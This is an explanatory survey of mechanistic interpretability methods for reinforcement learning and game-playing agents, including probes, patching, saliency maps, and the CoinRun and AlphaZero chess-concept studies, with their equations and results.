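# Mechanistic interpretability of reinforcement learning agents and game-playing systems

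## How agents are trained and how their networks are examined

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally and how those computations produce its output. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by having it try actions and adjust itself according to the rewards that follow. Researchers who apply mechanistic interpretability to reinforcement learning study networks that play chess, push boxes around a warehouse, find their way through mazes or move a robot arm. Engineers choose the network's architecture and the reward, and training sets the weights, often many millions of them. A chess network trained this way may have learned a huge number of rules of thumb, or it may have learned to work out what happens three moves later. Researchers can rarely tell which from its games alone, so they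 read the numbers inside the network and change some of them to see how its play changes.

### Reward, policy and value

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $s$, picks an action $a$, and gets back a number, the reward $r$. This notation is standard (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). In chess, the state is the board, the action is a legal move, and the only reward is for the result of the game. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability it gives to each action in each state. The policy network is the network or output head that computes these probabilities. A head is the last few layers of a network, which turn the internal numbers of a shared body into one kind of output.

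Good play often means giving up something now for more later, so the agent learns to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which distant ones count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. Value also depends on who is playing, because the same chess position is worth more to a player who can find the winning moves.

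Many agents learn a policy and a value estimate side by side. The policy network is then the actor, and the value network, which predicts $V(s)$, is the critic. After each action the critic compares what it expected with what happened:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the critic put the old state at 0.5, the action brought no reward, and the critic puts the new state at 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta$ is $0.72 - 0.5 = 0.22$. The action turned out better than expected, so the update makes the actor more likely to choose it in that state and moves the critic's old estimate up. Both start out bad, and each improves on the other's output. Actor and critic often share most of their layers, which complicates interpretation later: a feature in the shared body may serve the prediction, the choice, or both.

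An agent is model-free if its designers neither gave it a model that predicts the next state nor built it to learn one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with MuZero, which learns an explicit model of its environment and runs a planning algorithm on it. A model-free agent has no such component, so if it plans at all, it must have learned to do so inside its ordinary layers.

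### AlphaZero, with and without its search

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe one network with two heads, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. Given a position $s$, one head outputs a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and the other outputs a number $v$ that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

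Training begins with the program playing itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure outside the network that explores sequences of moves. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, preferring moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy head rates as likely, and that led to good values before. AlphaZero took its search rule from its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which at each step picks the move with the highest

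$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\; p(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated after the move, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the current position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much weight the search gives to exploration. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for every move on the path.

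At the end, the share of visits that went to each move from the current position becomes a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its move from them. When the game is over, its result $z$ (−1, 0 or +1) is known as well, and the network learns from both by minimising

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value head to predict the actual result, the second trains the policy head to match the visit shares, and the third keeps the weights small.

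In an invented example, the policy head gives a quiet move 50% and a sacrifice 10%, but 560 of the 800 simulations go through the sacrifice. The sacrifice's target is therefore 70%, and the update moves the head's 10% towards it. In similar positions, the next search starts from better suggestions and so produces better targets. AlphaZero repeated this loop over 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using several thousand specialised chips. The same method works for different games, but a trained network does not transfer well between them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

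These networks are interesting to study because the policy head learns to give in one pass an answer that the search had to examine hundreds of positions to find. It could do this by recognising patterns or by doing some of the looking ahead itself, and the loss would be the same either way.

"AlphaZero" can mean the full engine or just its neural network. The engine combines the network with MCTS and examines about 80,000 chess positions a second. It looks ahead because its designers programmed it to search. The network alone proposes a move after one pass over the position, and what happens in that pass is an open question. The network can be a strong player even without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search in Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine whose network is a transformer, and the network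 still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

### Reading the activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. In a convolutional network, they are arranged in channels, each a map with one number per location. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to interpret activations. Researchers can start from a concept and look for what corresponds to it in the network, or break the network into parts and then ask what each part does.

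The usual tool for the first approach is the linear probe. Researchers run the network on many positions, record the activations $h$ at some layer, label each position with the concept they care about (whether the king is in check, say), and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $g$ is a softmax if the concept has classes and does nothing if it is a quantity. The network stays frozen; only $W$ and $b$ change. If the probe does well on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

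High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network represents a concept, because the probe may be computing the concept itself. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If a concept is just as easy to read from the board, finding it in the network means little. Another baseline is a copy of the network with random weights, which still passes on a scrambled version of its input that a probe can exploit. When Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict where a piece would land two moves later, accuracy was 92% on the trained network and 15% on the random one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also recommend control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels, to measure how much it can memorise. A failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent, since the network may represent it in a form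 that a weighted sum cannot recover.

The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the activations $h_\ell$ of an intermediate layer and sends them straight through the final output head:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

A logit is a score before it is converted into a probability. In a language model, $W_U$ turns activations into scores for words. In a game-playing network, the policy head replaces $W_U$ and gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This method assumes that middle layers store information in the format that the last layer takes as input. Where they don't, the result can be misleading. Even a clear result doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

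Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong to the second approach and need no concept in advance. Researchers have often found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE tries to pull them apart. It computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

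and training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ can set entries to zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, but the penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of its entries at zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that excite an entry most and give it a name.

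There are good reasons to treat the names given to SAE features as tentative, even when they are persuasive. An SAE's reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting an SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4 reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of its features. An SAE also describes what a layer holds without explaining what the layer does. Transcoders partly address this by imitating a layer's computation, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies them to Leela together with a sparse version of attention.

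### Changing the activations

None of these readings shows that the network relies on what the researcher has found. For that, someone has to interfere.

The bluntest way is ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. To remove one concept and leave the rest of the layer alone, researchers can take the direction $w$ that a probe has found and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

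$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If an agent plays worse after a component of its network is set to zero, later parts of the network depended on that component. But zero may be a value the layer never normally produces, in which case the ablation may disrupt the network more generally. Ablating a random component of the same size is a sensible check for this. If play stays the same, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

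Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one that differs in some detail, such as a missing pawn, then runs it on the clean input again with one activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the output changes substantially, the activation carried information about the missing pawn and the output depended on it. Patching in the other direction, from an input with some property into one without it, tests whether the activation is enough to produce the behaviour.

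Researchers often measure the effect of a patch in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a network gives the correct move a probability of 60%. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the log-odds are 0.41. If the patch lowers the probability to 20%, the odds fall to 0.25 and the log-odds to −1.39, so the causal effect is a drop of 1.79 (from the unrounded figures). Log-odds make it easier to see important changes near 0% and 100%, which look small as probabilities. A fall from 99% to 97% is a drop of 1.12 in log-odds, because the chance of a mistake has tripled, while a fall from 50% to 48% is a drop of only 0.08. The measure also works on positions the network gets wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses it on chess puzzles where the network gives the correct move only a small probability, which an intervention can still lower.

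If the corrupted input differs from the clean one in every respect, nearly every activation will matter and the experiment won't isolate anything. Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes to the board that altered the strong network's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network. They reasoned that shallow rules of thumb would miss these changes.

Steering adds something to the activations where ablation takes something away:

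$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is often the difference between the average activations in two sets of situations, such as those with and without a certain object in view, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. If behaviour shifts in the expected direction, $v$ has causal influence, but this does not show how the network normally produces that behaviour. As Barez and colleagues warn, the intervention may disturb several features at once or work through a route the network does not otherwise use, and a direction that works in one setting may fail in another.

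A probe can decode information from a network that the network barely uses. The clearest demonstration comes from language models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models from three families complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Probing alone would therefore have suggested that all three models planned the rhyme in advance. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models almost none did, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it.

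### Look-ahead, planning and search

An agent's future actions can be easy to predict for reasons other than planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read off many of its future outputs, even though the model does no planning. An agent in a corridor with one exit is a similar case. Definitions of planning therefore have to refer to how the network uses its representations of the future.

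A network looks ahead when it uses internal representations of future moves to choose its current move. For example, a chess network looks ahead if it plays a knight fork because it represents the capture two moves later, and would play something else without that representation. Playing the fork only because it recognises the arrangement of pieces does not count as look-ahead, however good the move is.

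Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions presupposed an explicit world model, but this one allows any way of predicting consequences, so it can apply to model-free agents. Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to test. A probe can find a plan and a patch can show that the plan affects what the agent does, but showing evaluation requires catching the agent dropping or repairing a plan that would have failed.

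Search means generating several candidate plans, comparing them and selecting the best. An agent that drafts one route, finds it blocked and revises it is planning without necessarily searching, since it may never have compared two routes. In chess, "search" usually refers to the MCTS outside the network. Researchers disagree about whether the network does anything similar internally.

People easily confuse the three, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead along a single line of play, and they state that they did not test whether it compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the same engine's network considers several move sequences. That is a step towards search, but it counts as search only if the network also compares the sequences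 and the comparison decides the move.

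## What visual agents respond to: saliency maps and feature visualization

An agent that plays from video must work out from pixels alone where the balls, enemies and walls are. An early and still popular way to study this is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the game screen that marks where changes to the image change the network's output. Most of the early work used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console.

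### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured how much an agent's output changes when a small patch of the screen goes out of focus. For each location $(i,j)$ they mixed the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of it, $B_t$:

$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 over several pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one soft spot. The network then processes both versions, and the saliency of the location is

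$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the policy head's logits, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with the last one blurred. Suppose three actions have logits 2, 0 and 1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The saliency at the ball is then ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down gives the map. Using the critic's value estimate instead of the logits gives a second map, which often looks quite different.

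Gradient-based maps, also called Jacobian maps, use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. They take much less computation, since one backward pass covers the whole screen. But a derivative describes the effect of tiny changes, and the pixel changes that most change the output may together produce an image the game would never show. Greydanus and colleagues found such maps hard to read.

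Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps seemed to reveal strategies that were hard to see in the play itself. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up that shot, its paddle was salient but the ball was not. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent. Another possible explanation is that the agent already had most of the information the blur removed, because it had a memory of earlier frames and the method blurs only the latest one.

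In one of their experiments, the cue that the maps should reveal was known in advance. They planted "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's preferred action, and trained networks to imitate the expert. Control networks got random hints. The two groups looked alike in play, but their saliency maps clearly differed. Among 31 students who watched both kinds of network play Breakout, the share who picked the control as the more robust player rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. The method can evidently find a strong cue in a fixed place, but it is harder to establish whether it supports claims about strategy.

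### Moving the bricks

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three explanations of this kind with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the state of the game. Moving an enemy in Toybox produces an ordinary game screen, whereas blurring a patch of the screen does not. For each altered state, they computed perturbation maps, gradient maps and object maps, which are made by masking a whole object and measuring the change in output.

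In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is salient, so researchers had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If this first explanation were right, the saliency should move with the tunnel when the bricks are shifted sideways. But saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together also didn't reproduce the original pattern.

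The other two came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, while saliency on the score followed nearly the same course as in the unmodified game. The agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map did not show which changes would reduce rewards the most. Enemies near the player also looked more salient than distant ones. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency was never stronger than 0.07.

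They concluded that saliency maps are exploratory. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but many accounts of what the network has learned fit the same highlighted region, and only an experiment can distinguish between them. They recommended that researchers specify which objects are salient, what representation the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results, so that others know what to change in the game to prove the claim wrong.

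The original map may still have been accurate despite the Breakout result. An agent that usually digs on one side of the wall may respond to a tunnel there and ignore one elsewhere. In that case, the map correctly showed what the agent responded to in that frame, and the mistake was to generalise to all tunnels.

A bright patch therefore shows only that blurring that place in that frame changes the output being explained. A dark patch doesn't show that the network ignores that place, because the network may get the same information from somewhere else. The meaning of a bright patch also depends on which output the map explains. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that some agents output one number per action that combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, so a bright patch may reflect either.

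Gradient maps can miss a real dependence. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, so they know from its design what affects what. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which an infinitesimal change cannot shift. Smoothing that step recovered the dependence. Maier and colleagues have so far studied only the console, not a trained agent.

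The most convincing recent saliency work uses maps to make predictions. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) summed saliency over whole objects and tracked the totals through training, with ten agents for each of four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency by the end of training in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value. The share was about 20% in agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the actor-critic agents played as before. Changes to the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of the agents. Three other saliency methods showed the same reliance on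 bricks. The totals cover only objects labelled in advance, so they would miss a cue nobody thought to label.

### Features inside a CoinRun agent

A saliency map of the screen doesn't show what happens in the layers between the pixels and the output. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined those layers in an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to a coin at the end of the level. The game generates its levels at random, so memorising them doesn't help. The network had five convolutional layers and no memory, and it saw one 64 × 64 image at a time. Since the coin was the only reward, the network's value output was roughly the chance of finishing the level.

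Hilton and colleagues first tried gradient-based feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. This works well on networks that classify photographs. Beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network, however, every variation they tried produced only clouds of colour. They suspect this is because the game requires little visual ability. A network can recognise a coin from a few pixels, and such a shortcut behaves unpredictably on images unlike the game's.

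They instead recorded the third convolutional layer's activations on a few thousand real frames and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers with a few recurring patterns. Each row of the table was one location in one frame and each column was one of the layer's 32 channels, so each pattern was a direction in activation space. The image patches that activated a direction most strongly showed what it detected, such as coins, buzzsaws or the ends of platforms. Most directions nearly matched a single channel.

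To find out how these features affected the value output, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

$A(x)$ is the layer's activations on frame $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value output. The method scales the activations up from zero and adds up each one's effect as they increase. The resulting attributions sum to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they divide the value estimate (relative to a baseline of zero activation) among the features. The same calculation works for the policy's outputs. Coins usually had positive attributions and hazards negative ones, though one buzzsaw feature had both signs in neighbouring positions. Applying NMF to these attributions instead of the raw activations picked out the features that mattered most.

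The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features often explained why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until the agent could no longer avoid it. The value estimate also once fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

The strongest evidence came from editing the network. To blind the agent to a feature, Hilton and colleagues built the ablation of its direction permanently into the next layer's weights. They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded the share it failed, by cause:

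| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both edits mainly had the effects expected from the feature labels. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the last row's third figure.) The blindness was only partial, however. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network failed because of visible buzzsaws much less often than that, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

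### The diversity hypothesis

The layer with interpretable features represented objects and their positions, which CoinRun also randomises. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to develop at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at that level. A network trained on the same few game levels can rely on accidental details of the background, but one that keeps encountering new layouts needs features that work across them, and people are more likely to recognise those.

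To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged whether eight features of each agent were interpretable. For each number of levels, the table gives the average of the four published ratings, with their range in brackets.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
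| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

Every agent completed over 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the difference did not show in training scores. The trend is large, but the judgements were subjective. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on from how smoothly its value estimate rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Interpretability and success on unseen levels also rose together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of generalisation. Randomising the look of the game's objects, another way to add diversity, did not improve the clouds of colour.

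Later work has done little to confirm or refute the hypothesis. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares saliency maps for five CoinRun agents, but each trained on only ten levels, so the comparison cannot show the effect of training on more levels. An interpretable coin feature also does not establish what an agent is pursuing, since CoinRun agents in a later experiment ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level.

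### Pong through random layers

An agent can also play well without learning any visual features in its convolutional layers. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave these layers random weights and trained only the layers after them. The first trained layer had 64 neurons, each of which computed a weighted sum of 3,136 random features and set negative results to zero. Norton counted a neuron as active if its average output exceeded 0.01, and compared the number of active neurons with that in networks where every layer was trained.

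| Game | Active neurons, random layers | Active neurons, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1–11 | 58–64 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

Norton's summary gives 1–3 neurons for Pong without random repeats of the agent's actions, but in the detailed results the winning agents in that setting used 3–8. The agents with only one or two active neurons lost on average. With random repeats phased in during training, three agents that played well used 5, 7 and 11 neurons.

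Setting the active neurons to zero dropped every Pong agent to −21, the worst possible score. This is not very surprising, because it disables nearly the whole layer, and fully trained networks fail in the same way. Keeping only the active neurons is a better test. One agent with three active neurons scored 14.8 with only those neurons and 15.2 with the full layer, which rules out an important role for neurons that fire rarely. In Freeway, some agents scored the same with their active neurons removed, because holding "up" constantly earns about 65% of the best score. Norton left those agents out of the Freeway count.

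Norton also examined a three-neuron Pong agent and labelled one neuron a value encoder, because it barely distinguished between actions but tracked the value estimate. Removing the neuron cut the average score from 19.4 to 7.4. The value head doesn't choose moves, so the policy must have depended on this neuron too, and the label is at best incomplete.

Norton takes the number of active neurons as a rough measure of how many independent things an agent must track in a game. Ordering the games by this number fits their estimated complexity, but there are only four games and the estimates are loose. A layer with three active neurons is small enough to study one neuron at a time, but it is still hard to work out what each neuron responds to on the screen because each combines thousands of random features.

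## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The CoinRun features represented objects on the screen, such as coins and buzzsaws, but chess concepts are often less visible. King safety depends on the relative positions of many pieces, and a threat of mate concerns a move not yet played. Chess players have names for hundreds of such ideas, and programmers have written code that computes many of them, so researchers can check whether a network trained without human games has learned to represent them.

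### Probing every layer throughout training

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for AlphaZero's chess network. They define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that calculates a position's total score from separate hand-written formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and so on. They wrote another 116 functions themselves, for things like forks, pins and pawn structure.

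They drew positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's activations after each of its 20 blocks of layers, which gave 16,384 numbers per block. They repeated this at many checkpoints over a million training steps. For every combination of concept, block and checkpoint they then fitted a separate linear probe:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(w^\top h_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

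Here $h_n$ is the block's activations on position $n$ and $c_n$ is the concept's value there. For yes-or-no concepts, the prediction also passes through a sigmoid. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the block and has less capacity to compute the concept itself.

McGrath and colleagues scored each probe by its $r^2$ on positions left out of its training, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts they used a similar score, where 0 is no better than a coin flip. As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw board and on random target numbers. They plotted the scores by block and training step, in charts they call what-when-where plots. The positions stay the same throughout, so if a score rises, the network's representation must have changed.

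### Which concepts became decodable

The accuracy of many probes began to climb at around 32,000 training steps. Probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score early in training, but their accuracy began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From step 64,000 onwards, a probe applied after ten blocks could predict the total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75.

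Decoding whether the player can capture the opponent's queen became easier over AlphaZero's early blocks, while decoding whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept getting easier through the whole network. Computing a mate threat requires considering the opponent's possible next moves, so McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead. Researchers later changed activations in Leela to test whether a network uses such information to choose its move.

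Linear probe scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms instead peaked in an early block of the trained network and then fell sharply. The network may use this information for something else and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In either case, someone who examined only the last layer would miss it.

Some concepts never became decodable, and many of these involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty on the probe may partly explain this, since there are more pawns than other pieces and information about them may be spread over many neurons. Other concepts were already easy to decode from the raw board.

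Some of the probes' errors seem to reflect a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In all 12 that favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

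A separate analysis tried to predict AlphaZero's value output $v$ from the concepts themselves:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w^\top c + b)$$

When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the weights took about 128,000 training steps to settle near the piece values taught to beginners. With Stockfish's broader terms as inputs, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Space began to matter late and had little weight. These weights summarise how the value output varies with the concepts, but the value head may not compute its output from those concepts.

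### Openings and style of play

AlphaZero's opening moves changed soon after it learned the basic value of the pieces. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the probability its policy head gave to the four most familiar replies to 1.e4 rose from about 20% to 80%.

McGrath and colleagues compared this with five centuries of human games, using entropy to measure how varied White's first moves were. If all 20 possible first moves were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.32 bits. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone played 1.e4, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. In three AlphaZero training runs, it fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02. AlphaZero started with all moves equally likely, so its entropy could only fall, which makes the contrast less surprising.

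Separate training runs sometimes produced different opening preferences. Against the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening for White, two runs gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin defence (3…Nf6), and two others gave nearly as much to 3…a6. Chess theorists rate the two replies about equally, so the difference between runs may be largely due to chance.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, also compared AlphaZero's checkpoints by looking at 100 games from each pairing before he saw the quantitative results. He found that AlphaZero misjudged material in complicated positions at 16,000 steps but had largely stopped doing so by 32,000. The version at 64,000 steps handled king safety better, and the one at 128,000 was better still at predicting which attacks would succeed. This fits the order in which the concepts began to predict the value output.

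Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the checkpoints play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The checkpoint at 64,000 steps was 365 Elo points stronger than the one at 32,000 in sharp openings and 343 points stronger in quiet ones. For the next pair of checkpoints, the gaps were 152 and 123 points. The differences between sharp and quiet openings are small, and quiet openings also led to more draws. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

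### Patterns without labels, and doubts about probes

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so McGrath and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the method used on CoinRun, and extracted 36 patterns from each block. One pattern in the first block marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. Convolutions pass information between neighbouring squares, so the network needs more blocks to work out longer moves. In the third block, a pattern showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves, such as the capture of an undefended queen. Most patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained, a problem that researchers have since tried to address with sparse dictionaries.

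McGrath and colleagues caution that, because chess concepts tend to occur together, a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept it was trained on. The usual remedy is to change one concept while holding the others fixed, but the rules of chess often prevent this. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

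Limiting the probe's capacity also has a drawback, because a very sparse probe can miss information that is present in the activations. For example, if one channel activates on the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured, a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often and fail on the rest. A low score on a concept like threats is also hard to interpret, because the network may detect every threat but weigh them differently from Stockfish.

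### Comparing probes with behaviour in Hex

One way to test whether an agent can use a concept is to give it a position that it needs the concept to win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined such tests with probes on an AlphaZero agent that played Hex on a 9 × 9 board. In Hex, players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two edges wins. A basic pattern is the bridge, two stones that can be joined through either of two empty cells, so that if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other.

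Lovering and colleagues trained probes for nine concepts, using 2,500 boards for each. They then scrambled the cells in the same way on every board, trained new probes, and subtracted their accuracy from that of the original probes. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. For the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per concept. In tests of patterns like the bridge, the agent won if it replied correctly and lost otherwise.

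By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. The full agent with search began to pass the tests about halfway through training, before the policy head could pass them alone and before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them. This may overstate the role of search, since it can win a forced position just by trying the moves.

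The same pattern was easiest to decode from the last layers when completing it would win the game at once, and from the middle layers when it was only a step towards a later win. This may be because recognizing an immediate win requires information from the whole board, or because an immediate win bears more directly on the choice of move.

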